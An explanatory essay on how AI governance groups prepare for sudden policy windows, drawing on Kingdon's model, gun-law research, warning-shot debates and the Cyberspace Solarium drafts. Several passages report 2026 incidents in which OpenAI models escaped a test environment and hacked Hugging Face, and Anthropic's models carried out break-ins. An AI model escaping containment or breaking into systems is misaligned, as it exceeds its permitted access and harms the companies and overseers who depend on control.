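# Rapid-response capacity for AI governance: preparing for sudden policy windows

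## What a policy window is and what preparing for one involves

When an AI system causes a serious accident, an advocacy group that already has a bill drafted can send it to a legislator's office the same afternoon. A group that starts drafting that day may need weeks to settle the definitions, the penalties and the choice of agency, and by then the legislator may be working on something else.

A policy window is a limited period in which it becomes possible to change a law or policy that was previously out of reach. Rapid-response capacity is what an organisation builds beforehand so that it can act within such a period. In AI governance (the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI), the organisations building it include think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and the foundations that fund them. Their aims can differ. A 2026 chapter on AI crises from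 Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, includes among the advocates of AI governance people who fear an existential catastrophe, people who want to soften economic disruption, and people who want governance to protect national industries or even speed AI up. All of them can try to use the same window, and so can AI companies' lobbyists.

### Kingdon's three streams

Most writing on policy windows goes back to a 1984 study of US federal policymaking by the political scientist John Kingdon. In his multiple streams model, three kinds of activity run side by side, mostly independently, rather than in a sequence where officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best.

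Kingdon describes three streams: problems, proposals and politics. Officials face far more problems than they can attend to, and a problem gets their attention when a statistic worsens, an existing programme visibly fails, or something dramatic happens. Specialists in and around government propose, criticise and amend ideas, sometimes for decades, until an idea looks workable and enough people will accept it. Kingdon called this "softening up". The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups press for, and how elected officials read the national mood.

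A policy window opens when someone can join a problem, a proposal and a political motive to act. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) compares this moment to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time and reputation in a proposal and pushes it when a window opens. For example, specialists might argue for years over a proposal that AI developers must report serious incidents to a federal agency, while nobody in Congress has a reason to care. If an accident then puts the problem on the front pages and a committee chair facing re-election wants something to sponsor, the one group that knows both the text and the chair's staff can bring them the proposal.

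Preparation matters because attention jumps within days, while proposals take years to develop. Once the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Kingdon's next sentence adds that the proposal must already have been discussed and revised, so a draft that nobody outside the organisation has read meets only half the requirement.

The multiple streams model is so loosely defined that it can describe almost any reform afterwards, but it is much weaker at forecasting one. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the model, of which only 334 set out to apply it. They also repeat an older complaint that researchers share the model's vocabulary without sharing definitions.

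Kingdon's account also comes from one very large political system, where he thought entrepreneurs were like surfers waiting for a big wave. In smaller places, they can sometimes create the opportunity themselves. Cairney cites a Canadian town's emergency-management policy, with $100,000 of funding, and London's congestion charge as cases small enough for one entrepreneur to influence all three streams. Groups can also shorten the time an idea takes to gain acceptance by importing a policy that another country has tried, or by taking the issue to a friendlier institution. Moving an issue to another institution is difficult, though. The Scottish Parliament took over the smoking ban by recasting a workplace-safety matter as one of public health. Cairney once described this as the first of potentially many such shifts, but he saw no other in ten years.

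### Focusing events and fading attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event in the problem stream, such as an accident or attack, that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, defined it more precisely in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare; it does harm or reveals that harm could come; the harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or community; and officials and the public learn of it at practically the same time. Officials therefore have no head start in deciding what the problem is, and outside groups can compete to define it.

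Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which events will hold attention. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) used his definition to argue that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over weeks, and its harm was not confined to one place. Officials usually learn of such problems through accumulating statistics. The same distinction applies to AI policy. A model breaking out of its test environment is an event, whereas gradual job loss to automation shows up as a series of statistics. A group worried about jobs may never see a sudden accident, so it would do better to prepare for the publication of a bad employment figure.

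Attention then fades, in a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 as an issue-attention cycle. People are alarmed when they discover a problem, then lose interest as they grasp what solving it would cost. Birkland agrees that attention fades but argues that lasting change can happen first, as when the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Chatham House adds that a window can also close because rival authorities and those with veto power reassert themselves, threatened interests regroup, or another crisis arrives. Many disasters open no window at all, DeLeo and colleagues note, so preparation may go unused.

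### How much notice each kind of window gives

For anyone deciding what to have ready, the useful way to sort windows is by the warning they give.

Policy windows opened by incidents come without warning. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful AI models, days after news that OpenAI models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

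Executive orders, which are written directives from the US president, come with only days of notice, and often only for people who have seen a leak. A draft usually goes through the White House budget office and the affected agencies, commonly in at least three versions, but no law requires the president to follow this process. On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump declined to sign one version of an order on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), PBS reported. He signed an order twelve days later.

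A consultation, in which a government or its partners ask for written views by a set date, typically gives people weeks to respond. It can draw so few responses that officials are able to read them all. An online consultation for the next global AI summit drew 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

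Summits and elections give months of warning. By mid-August 2026, the Swiss communications office (BAKOM) had published the dates of the Geneva AI summit, 21 and 22 June 2027, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Elections are even more regular, and Cairney cites a statistical study of Canadian politics in which they were the most frequent source of windows. Elections open windows for repealing rules as readily as for making new ones. After the 2024 US election, the incoming administration revoked an order directing federal agencies to evaluate AI safety risks. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 blog post on preparing for AI crises, gabsherm counts the revocation as a loss, while the new administration presented such changes as freeing developers from bureaucracy.

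Windows differ in origin as well as in notice. The political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, in a passage that Hudson quotes, distinguishes windows that open in the problem stream from those that open in the politics stream. After an incident, officials look for an answer to a problem, whereas after an election, new officeholders arrive with favourite policies and look for problems to attach them to. The same proposal may therefore need two covering notes, one starting from the harm in the news and the other from the winning party's promises.

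### The parts of rapid-response capacity

An organisation, or more often a loose group of organisations, needs six things in place before a policy window opens. Organisations usually divide the work as described below, though a large think tank may do several of these jobs itself.

| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen scenarios | A short list of the events and political openings worth preparing for | Think tanks and university researchers |
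| Pre-drafted policy | A proposal, bill, order or agreement that exists before there is political demand for it | Think tanks and law schools for the text, advocacy groups for the sponsors |
| Expert network | Specialists whom someone has recruited, vetted and trained in advance to answer officials' questions at short notice | Universities and research institutes, with a think tank coordinating |
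| Fast money | Grants with a short application and a decision within hours or days instead of months | Foundations and individual donors |
| Runbook | A written list of who does what, in what order, once a defined kind of event occurs | Each organisation for itself, or a coalition |
| Follow-through | Work on amendments, agency rules, budgets and enforcement after the news has moved on | Advocacy groups and think tanks, if funders keep paying |

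The runbook does nothing until somebody decides to use it. That decision, to drop ordinary work and start the runbook, is called activation.

According to gabsherm, drafting is the part of preparation that is furthest along. Groups such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Federation of American Scientists and RAND already produce testimony and draft frameworks. gabsherm argues that safety advocates lack proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, descriptions of the problem that officials have seen before the crisis, and long relationships with the legislative staff who draft bills. Industry is better positioned, with over 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. The post offers this argument as a hypothesis to test, and one of its own observations counts against it. In all three of its examples of crisis legislation (the 2008 bank rescue,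 the PATRIOT Act and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks), the winning text came through relationships inside government. Outside groups may get further by supplying material to the officials who draft the legislation than by trying to draft it themselves.

Follow-through is the easiest part to leave out, because the work seems finished once the president signs or the summit ends. Cairney warns that officials under pressure often adopt a vague solution to an ill-defined problem. British governments enthusiastically embraced "prevention" in public services with little discussion of how to deliver it. The kill-switch bill would likewise leave a federal cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so a good part of the argument would begin after enactment.

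Containing the harm itself is emergency response, which belongs to governments and companies and is not one of these six parts. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked British hospitals out of patient data. Security firms and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the emergency response, and by that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. The policy change came afterwards, when the British government centralised its handling of cyber crises. Emergency response and policy work compete for the same people. A security specialist who is busy restoring a hospital's computers cannot brief a parliamentary committee that afternoon, so an expert network made up largely of such specialists may have no one available when it is needed.

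### What a bill, an order and a declaration can compel

Windows also differ in what a group can achieve through them. A US bill has no legal force until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. It then binds companies and private citizens until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The kill-switch bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without the required switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defied a shutdown order.

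An executive order is quicker but weaker than legislation. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts can review it. Congress can write it into statute or, where the power was delegated, cancel its effect, and later presidents can generally revoke it. An order may also require little of private companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed in June 2026, gives federal agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days. For AI developers, it provides only a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release, and it states that nothing in the section on that framework authorises mandatory licensing.

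Summit declarations are weaker still. Unlike a treaty, a declaration is generally not legally binding, though it may carry political or moral force, according to the Department of Justice Canada. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Such a text mostly gives advocates a sentence to quote back to a government that endorsed it.

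A single draft will therefore not suit every window. A bill needs definitions that a court can apply, an agency to enforce it and a penalty. An order must rest on an existing legal power, and should name the official who must act and the date. The hard part of a declaration is finding wording that the United States and China will both accept, as they did in New Delhi.

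## Choosing which openings to prepare for

Few groups can write a bill, an order and a declaration for every event they can imagine, so they have to choose which events to prepare for. The best statistical evidence, which comes from US gun law, suggests that a disaster doesn't automatically help whoever wants stricter rules, but many groups choose as if it did.

### How mass shootings changed US gun laws

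In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied what state legislatures did in the year after a mass shooting. They searched a legal database for firearm bills in all 50 states from 1990 to 2014. The search found 20,409 bills, of which 3,199 became law, according to later slides by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra. Freelance paralegals read each one twice and marked whether it would tighten or loosen gun control. The researchers also counted 169 public mass shootings, in which someone shot dead at least four other people for reasons unrelated to gangs, drugs, other crime or a domestic dispute.

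They then compared the change in a state's lawmaking after a shooting with the change over the same period in states that had none. The comparison is fair only if shootings are roughly random with respect to gun politics. Of the 32 economic, demographic and political variables the researchers checked, only unemployment predicted a shooting, and earlier gun laws did not.

A shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state by 15%, or two to three extra bills in an average state. Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 48% more bills, while the 11% rise under Democratic control was too small to distinguish from chance. Republican-controlled legislatures also enacted 115% more laws loosening restrictions. The researchers found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions under either party.

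The 15% figure is the same in every version of the study, but the estimated rise in loosening laws varies. In an earlier draft, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2016) put the rise at 75%. In the journal article, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) write that the number "doubles", and UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* gives the published figure as 120%. The standard error in the slides implies a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 270%, so the data don't support an estimate more precise than "roughly doubled".

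The null result on tightening gun laws is also imprecise. For legislatures under Democratic control, the slides' figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. After shootings that killed ten or more people, the number of laws tightening gun control did increase significantly under both parties, though that finding rests on only 11 state-years.

Luca and colleagues suggest that a massacre can lead to looser gun laws because supporters of gun rights were better organised. Groups favouring gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and give money. Local voters do not seem to have been the cause. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of vote share in the counties where mass shootings happened.

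The pattern changed after 2014, when gun-control groups became better funded and organised. In 2020, states passed 42 laws tightening gun control and 14 loosening it, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Poliquin told the magazine to expect champions of stricter laws who are "ready to promote specific policies" each time the issue makes news. But the movement also spent more than $15 million on state races and helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia. Some of the change therefore came from replacing the people in office, and nobody has separated the effect of those elections from the effect of having proposals ready.

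### What carries over to AI

The gun study gives reason to expect that an AI incident will produce a burst of bills, and that the people who control the legislature and the best-organised groups around them will decide which become law. So a group that wants light regulation has as much reason to prepare for an AI accident as one that wants strict regulation.

The percentages do not apply to AI policy. Republicans and Democrats had held opposed positions on guns for decades, whereas the kill-switch bill has a sponsor from each party. Party is therefore a weaker guide on AI, and a group has to look at particular committee chairs and the president. Luca and colleagues also measured effects only in the state where the shooting happened, so their method would miss the national response that most people preparing for an AI incident hope for or fear. Finally, they averaged over 169 shootings, while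 AI policy has had only a handful of comparable incidents.

### Whether binding global rules need a crisis

State legislatures can pass gun laws in any year, with or without a crisis. By contrast, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper on AI crises, argues that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

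In their account, the deadlock has several causes. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it. Governments also disagree about basic facts, and regulators get most of their information from companies. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who could otherwise block them.

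Wilkinson and colleagues do not think crises reliably produce rules, let alone good ones. They name four factors that decide the outcome. The first is framing, because an incident that people see as one company's mistake does not seem to justify an exceptional response. Second, somebody must hold authority that others accept as legitimate, or the response stalls. Third, that authority needs an institutional pathway, such as an existing legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure, because crises speed up such mechanisms but rarely create them. Fourth, the main players' incentives must stay aligned long enough for the reform to survive after the alarm has passed.

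The financial crisis of 2007–08 comes closest to having all four. Banks failed in every major economy at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. New international capital rules for banks followed, and poorer countries had to live with them despite having little say in writing them. COVID-19 also harmed every country, but national governments improvised separate responses while the World Health Organization tried to coordinate them. The WannaCry attack led to reform in Britain but very little internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction.

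Three cases are too few to show which of the four factors matters most, and the researchers chose the cases for variety and identified the factors afterwards. Two nuclear accidents give their general point some support, though. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest rating on the international severity scale. Governments agreed two binding conventions within months of Chernobyl but only a non-binding action plan after Fukushima, so severity alone evidently does not determine whether binding agreements follow. A disaster is not always necessary either, since governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without one.

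The cases suggest matching the event to the level of government when choosing scenarios. A narrow technical failure may be enough to prompt reform of a national agency. A treaty probably requires an event that harms the major powers at the same time, and a body in which they can negotiate. Advocates can work on framing and pathways in advance, but they can do little to change what the US and Chinese governments want. Chatham House's proposal for ready-made treaties is based on this kind of advance work.

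### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that it prevents a response. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much to expect from one.

Those with high hopes reason that an AI catastrophe sounds abstract until something real happens. An incident also lets officials see the danger and know that their colleagues have seen it, so nobody has to be the first to raise a strange-sounding worry. The gun researchers offer some support, suggesting that where an issue is usually deadlocked, "salient events create opportunities for change that has been sought all along". According to the forum post *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, early AI safety arguments often assumed there would be no meaningful warning before catastrophe, but that assumption is weaker now, partly because models have turned out to be strong at some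 tasks and weak at others.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that usable shocks will come at all. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first people to get past them will be capable and determined, and the harm may be very large. Near-misses rarely make national headlines, and job losses build up too slowly to shock anyone. Officials may also fail to recognise a shock that does come. After a cyberattack, they will deal with the power cuts first and ask much later, if at all, how the attackers became so capable. By then, governments will have tightened the rules for infrastructure operators and left AI models alone.

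Leicht also worries that the first event to grip the public, such as a convincing deepfake, will concern a side issue and bring different experts and lobbies into the policy debate. Because people take positions after the first shock, a later and more relevant one would move them less.

In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern similarly calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, asks readers to imagine that an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. The news would arrive one hospital at a time, reported as a power cut in one place and a bad software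 update in another. By the time investigators had found the true cause, much of the public would have moved on.

A commenter on Elmore's post replied that groups can plan for "windows of opportunity" without hoping for disasters, by keeping proposals in reserve, using their credibility carefully and building relationships with officials before asking them for anything. Elmore agreed with all of this, and maintained only that somebody must also do the slow work of persuasion. The remaining disagreement is about how to divide time between everyday persuasion and work that is useful only if a window opens.

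*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post by people who want to halt frontier development, turns the dispute into a checklist. The criteria are whether an event is likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected, whether people would blame AI for it, whether they would turn against further AI development, and whether a policy response is ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, but investigators might never trace it to AI, given that they still haven't settled the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want more AI to help fight it. A cyberattack on infrastructure is easier to trace, but the public would most likely demand AI-powered defences. A group that wants faster adoption of defensive AI would call that a success, so each group has to rewrite the item about turning against AI to match its own aim.

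### Testing both views against 2026

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models drew national attention even though it killed nobody. AI's role was soon clear. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). This was much faster than Leicht feared, partly because the company responsible came forward. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that lawmakers took the hack as a rallying cry for regulation. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, described the hack and three break-ins by Anthropic's models as a warning shot.

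The incident did not produce the proposals, however. The posted draft of the kill-switch bill, which Lieu co-sponsors, is dated 13 July, three days before the disclosure, and a related bill on incident reporting dates from late June. The hack gave the sponsors a news story they could use to promote bills they had already drafted.

The attention then did not lead to federal law. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three AI bills in the Senate, none of which had a timetable for a vote. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to a lack of consensus and to President Trump's opposition to regulation. By late September,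 the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). This seems to support Leicht's worry about side issues.

People also disagreed about what the hack meant. A Lawfare article treats OpenAI's handling of it as an example of "criti-hype", warnings about AI's dangers that also advertise its power. The newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the hack was new and asks why it struck people when earlier incidents had not.

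It is too early for a verdict. Luca and colleagues counted laws over the year after a shooting, and the equivalent year for the July hack runs until July 2027. Congress is also still pursuing the subject. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation and a letter with 16 questions for OpenAI.

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported that a run of outages in email, air travel and banking had added to concern about AI, although the administration insists that the outages were not linked. By then Trump had promised to be "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), published on 26 November, Lieu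 is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. If it passes, the election will be part of the reason.

### A method for comparing scenarios

A group can start by listing ten to twenty events that might open a policy window in the next year. Some are scheduled, such as elections, summits and consultations. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists less regular ones, including a stock market crash tied to AI, whistleblowing by staff at a frontier lab, a foiled attempt at biological misuse, and an AI system that breaks widely used encryption. A bad employment figure also belongs on the list. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from August 2026, Leicht discusses how even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics.

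The list should include actions that officials can take without an act of Congress. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed an export control on Anthropic's most powerful models. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis leaves open whether this was a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a cybersecurity concern. In either case, it was an opening for a group with a proposal on export controls.

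The group then makes four estimates for each event. The first is the chance that the event both happens and opens a window, which is lower than the chance that it happens at all. The checklist helps with this estimate, since an event that people are slow to connect with AI may open a window for some other policy.

Next, the group should write down who would hold power during each opening and estimate the chance that these people would consider its proposal. If an incident happened in February 2027 rather than December 2026, a different Congress would respond, but the same president would hold the veto.

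The third estimate is how well a proposal fits the opening. After an attack on a water utility, officials will want ways to protect utilities, so a general proposal on reporting AI incidents would need a section on them. The type of policy instrument also limits how much of its aim the group could achieve.

The last is how much preparation raises the chance of success. If three allied organisations already have good drafts, a fourth draft adds little, however likely the event is.

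Multiplying the four gives an expected gain, which the group can compare with the hours each scenario needs. The same calculation works for a law the group wants to stop, such as a federal rule that overrides state AI laws (known as preemption). Readiness is then measured by how much it lowers the chance that the law passes. Before 2014, a gun-control group in a Republican-run state might have gained more from preparing amendments to a bill that loosened gun laws than from drafting one that tightened them.

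### A worked example

Suppose a group has 600 spare staff hours over the coming year and wants AI developers to report serious incidents to government. It assigns 100 points to a binding federal law, 40 to an executive order that sets up voluntary reporting, and 5 to a supportive sentence in a summit declaration. All numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

| | AI-assisted attack shuts a water utility | New executive order on frontier AI | Geneva summit, June 2027 |
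|---|---|---|---|
| What the group would prepare | Bill | Section of the order | Sentence in the declaration |
| Chance that a window opens | 30% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that those in power would consider the proposal | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Value if adopted (fit) | 100 points | 40 points | 5 points |
| Chance of adoption without preparation | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with preparation | 15% | 20% | 30% |
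| Expected gain from preparing | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 0.57 points |
| Hours needed | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Gain per 100 hours | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

For the water utility, the calculation is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 100 = 1.2. The 0.10 is the gain from readiness, 15% minus 5%.

With 600 hours, the group can prepare for the utility attack and the executive order, for a total of 2.1 points. The order and the summit would take 500 hours and yield 1.47 points, and the utility attack and the summit would take 700 hours, which is too many. The summit ranks last, even though it is almost certain to happen, because a sentence in a declaration is worth little to this group. A diplomatic organisation might value that sentence at 30 points, which would put the summit first.

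It helps to check which guess could change the choice. If the president has promised to veto any such bill, the chance that those in power would consider it might be 10% instead of 40%. The utility scenario would then fall to 0.3 points, and the order and the summit would become the better pair, at 1.47 points against 1.2. They are the better pair whenever that chance is below 19%, so the group should take a few hours to ask congressional staff about it before working 400 hours on a bill.

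The scenarios also overlap. If each includes the same 150 hours of work on defining a "serious incident", the group does that work only once, and all three fit into 600 hours instead of 900. A cautious group might still leave out the summit, which would reduce the total to 450 hours and leave 150 in reserve for an event nobody listed.

These scores are built from guesses, and multiplying guesses compounds their errors. Several people should make the estimates separately, then compare them, and repeat the process whenever power changes hands. For example, an estimate for Congress made in October 2026 was out of date by mid-November, after the midterm elections.

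## Writing laws and agreements before they are wanted

Once a group has chosen which policy windows to prepare for, it has to decide how far to develop each draft. A proposal can be a paragraph on a website or a finished bill with a senator ready to introduce it, and the bill takes several hundred more hours of work.

The best-documented recent attempt to write laws in advance comes from US cybersecurity. In 2018, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, made up of four legislators, four executive-branch officials and six people from outside government, to work out how the country should defend itself against serious cyberattacks. The commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) makes 82 recommendations and opens with a short story in which a congressional aide has to get a bill out overnight after a control-system failure causes a toxic railway accident in Baltimore. Four months later,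 the commission's staff published the kind of bills such an aide would need.

### Six stages of readiness

This table uses the proposal from the earlier worked example, that AI developers must report serious incidents to government. It divides up the 400 hours that the bill needed in that example. The total and the breakdown are both invented.

| Stage | What the group has | Hours | What it can now do |
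|---|---|---|---|
| One-page idea | The problem, the proposed rule and the agency that would enforce it | 10 | Get a first meeting |
| Memo | Several pages on legal basis, cost, objections and alternatives | 50 | Answer a sceptical official's questions |
| Bill text | Definitions, duties, deadlines and penalties in legal language | 120 | Let a legislator's office start editing the same day |
| Section-by-section explanation | A plain account of what each clause does and why | 20 | Let an aide who isn't a lawyer brief a legislator |
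| Named sponsor | A legislator, preferably on the right committee, who has agreed to introduce it | 80 | Introduce the bill or attach it to another one |
| Agreed coalition edits | Changes that allies have already accepted | 120 | Send Congress one text instead of five competing ones |

A group also loses some support and control in the later stages. Almost anyone can endorse "report serious incidents", but the bill's drafters have to settle whether an AI agent that deletes a customer's database has caused one, and some allies will leave over the answer. The Solarium staff wanted such disagreements to surface early. In FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), one task force leader recalls wanting recommendations "specific enough to where you could potentially disagree with them". FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that hosts the commission's successor, so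 it has an interest in the story. A sponsor will then have congressional lawyers redraft the text, and may trade parts of it away. US charities may lobby only in moderation, and asking a legislator to introduce a particular bill counts as lobbying.

So it rarely makes sense to take every idea through all six stages. On these numbers, in 360 hours a team could take six ideas as far as a memo, or almost finish one bill. A memo may be enough for an unlikely event, or for an executive order, which needs a willing official more than a sponsor.

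The Cyberspace Solarium Commission worked on a scale that few advocacy groups could match. Its staff, many of them on loan from federal agencies, held more than 300 interviews and turned 54 recommendations into over 250 pages of bills. But the commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020) carries a warning that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the text, which meant the staff didn't need 14 people to agree on every clause. The draft law on reporting cyber incidents also has two sections numbered 3 and refers to a subsection that doesn't exist. Congressional lawyers can fix such errors in an ordinary month, but in the week after an attack someone may paste the draft straight into a larger bill.

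### Modules, blanks and dates

Modular drafting means writing each part of a proposal so that it works without the others. A committee can then take only the part it has authority over, or the part that a crisis has made popular. The Solarium staff wrote separate bills for this reason and added instructions for combining them. For example, a note on the bill for a cyber planning office explains how to renumber it if Congress also adopts the bill creating a National Cyber Director.

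The staff put alternatives in square brackets where one module depended on another. One draft assigns a review of federal cyber centres to "[National Cyber Director] [the Department of Homeland Security]", because nobody knew whether there would be a National Cyber Director.

Drafters can bracket thresholds too, and a legislator can fill in the bracket in one meeting if the draft lists what other governments have chosen. In an AI incident law, the obvious figure to bracket is the reporting deadline. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), California requires a report within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's law allows 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's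 deadline for less urgent cases is fifteen days, which a column in The Progressive criticises as too slow.

Drafters can also leave some decisions to an agency after the law passes. The Solarium reporting bill required the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide which companies had to report and which incidents counted. Delegation makes a bill shorter and easier to agree on and lets experts set the details, but it postpones the argument over them, in this case by years.

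Drafts also go out of date. The review of cyber centres was due by 31 December 2021, whereas a deadline of "180 days after enactment" would never have needed changing. Another Solarium bill would have written the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center into law, but the director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that the centre would close. Similarly, any AI bill from 2024 that gives a job to the US AI Safety Institute needs rewriting, because the government has since restructured the institute and narrowed its mission. A reasonable schedule is to check each draft twice a year, and again after any election or agency reorganisation.

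### What Congress took from the Solarium drafts

The staff sent their bills to the relevant committees in July 2020. FCW (2020) reported that by August, nearly two dozen of the commission's recommendations had reached the House version of the annual defence bill, with somewhat less success in the Senate. On 3 December, negotiators for the two chambers published a joint text containing 25 of the 52 recommendations that needed legislation, according to FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020). President Trump vetoed the bill, but it became law when the Senate overrode him on New Year's Day 2021. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions drawn from 25 recommendations. Other counts range from 22 to 26.

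Some of these provisions were substantial. One created the National Cyber Director, a presidential adviser whom the Senate must confirm, and another let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable systems. But at least 11 of the 27 mainly ordered a study, a review or a report. For instance, the commission wanted a requirement for defence contractors to join a programme for sharing threat intelligence, but Congress told the Pentagon to assess whether that was feasible.

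One possible indication of how much the ready-made text helped is FDD's comparison of the Solarium commission with 51 national security commissions studied by the political scientist Jordan Tama. Commissions set up without a crisis had about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted. The most successful kind, which the executive branch creates in response to a crisis, averaged about half. FDD reports that Congress and the executive had implemented or partly implemented 58% of Solarium's recommendations within two years.

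These percentages measure different things, however. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) gives the commission's scores year by year. In 2022 only 30.5% of the recommendations counted as fully implemented, almost exactly Tama's average for commissions without a crisis. The share later rose to 48% and has since fallen. The drafts probably sped up adoption, since 22% of the recommendations were in force within a year, but it is hard to show from these figures that they made eventual adoption much more likely.

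Several other things also helped the commission. Two of the commissioners sat on the armed services committees, and one of them, Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee. The executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been policy director of the Senate committee. The defence bill passes every year, so proposals could always be attached to it. Cybersecurity was not yet a party issue. Because the pandemic had disrupted lobbying, committee staff who needed material for the bill found the commission's text unusually easy to get. An AI group can arrange only some of these conditions for itself.

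### SolarWinds, CIRCIA and the wait for a rule

On 13 December 2020, ten days after the negotiators published their text, the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose products manage computer networks. About 18,000 customers had received the updates. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, used the malicious code to break into nine federal agencies and around 100 companies. The security firm FireEye had found the hackers in its own network and chose to disclose the breach.

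SolarWinds can't explain the commission's success in the defence bill, because negotiators had settled the bill before anyone knew about the hack. The hack matters more for the incident-reporting bill, which had not made it into that law. If FireEye had kept quiet about the hack, the government might have remained unaware of it, and the draft was meant to prevent that.

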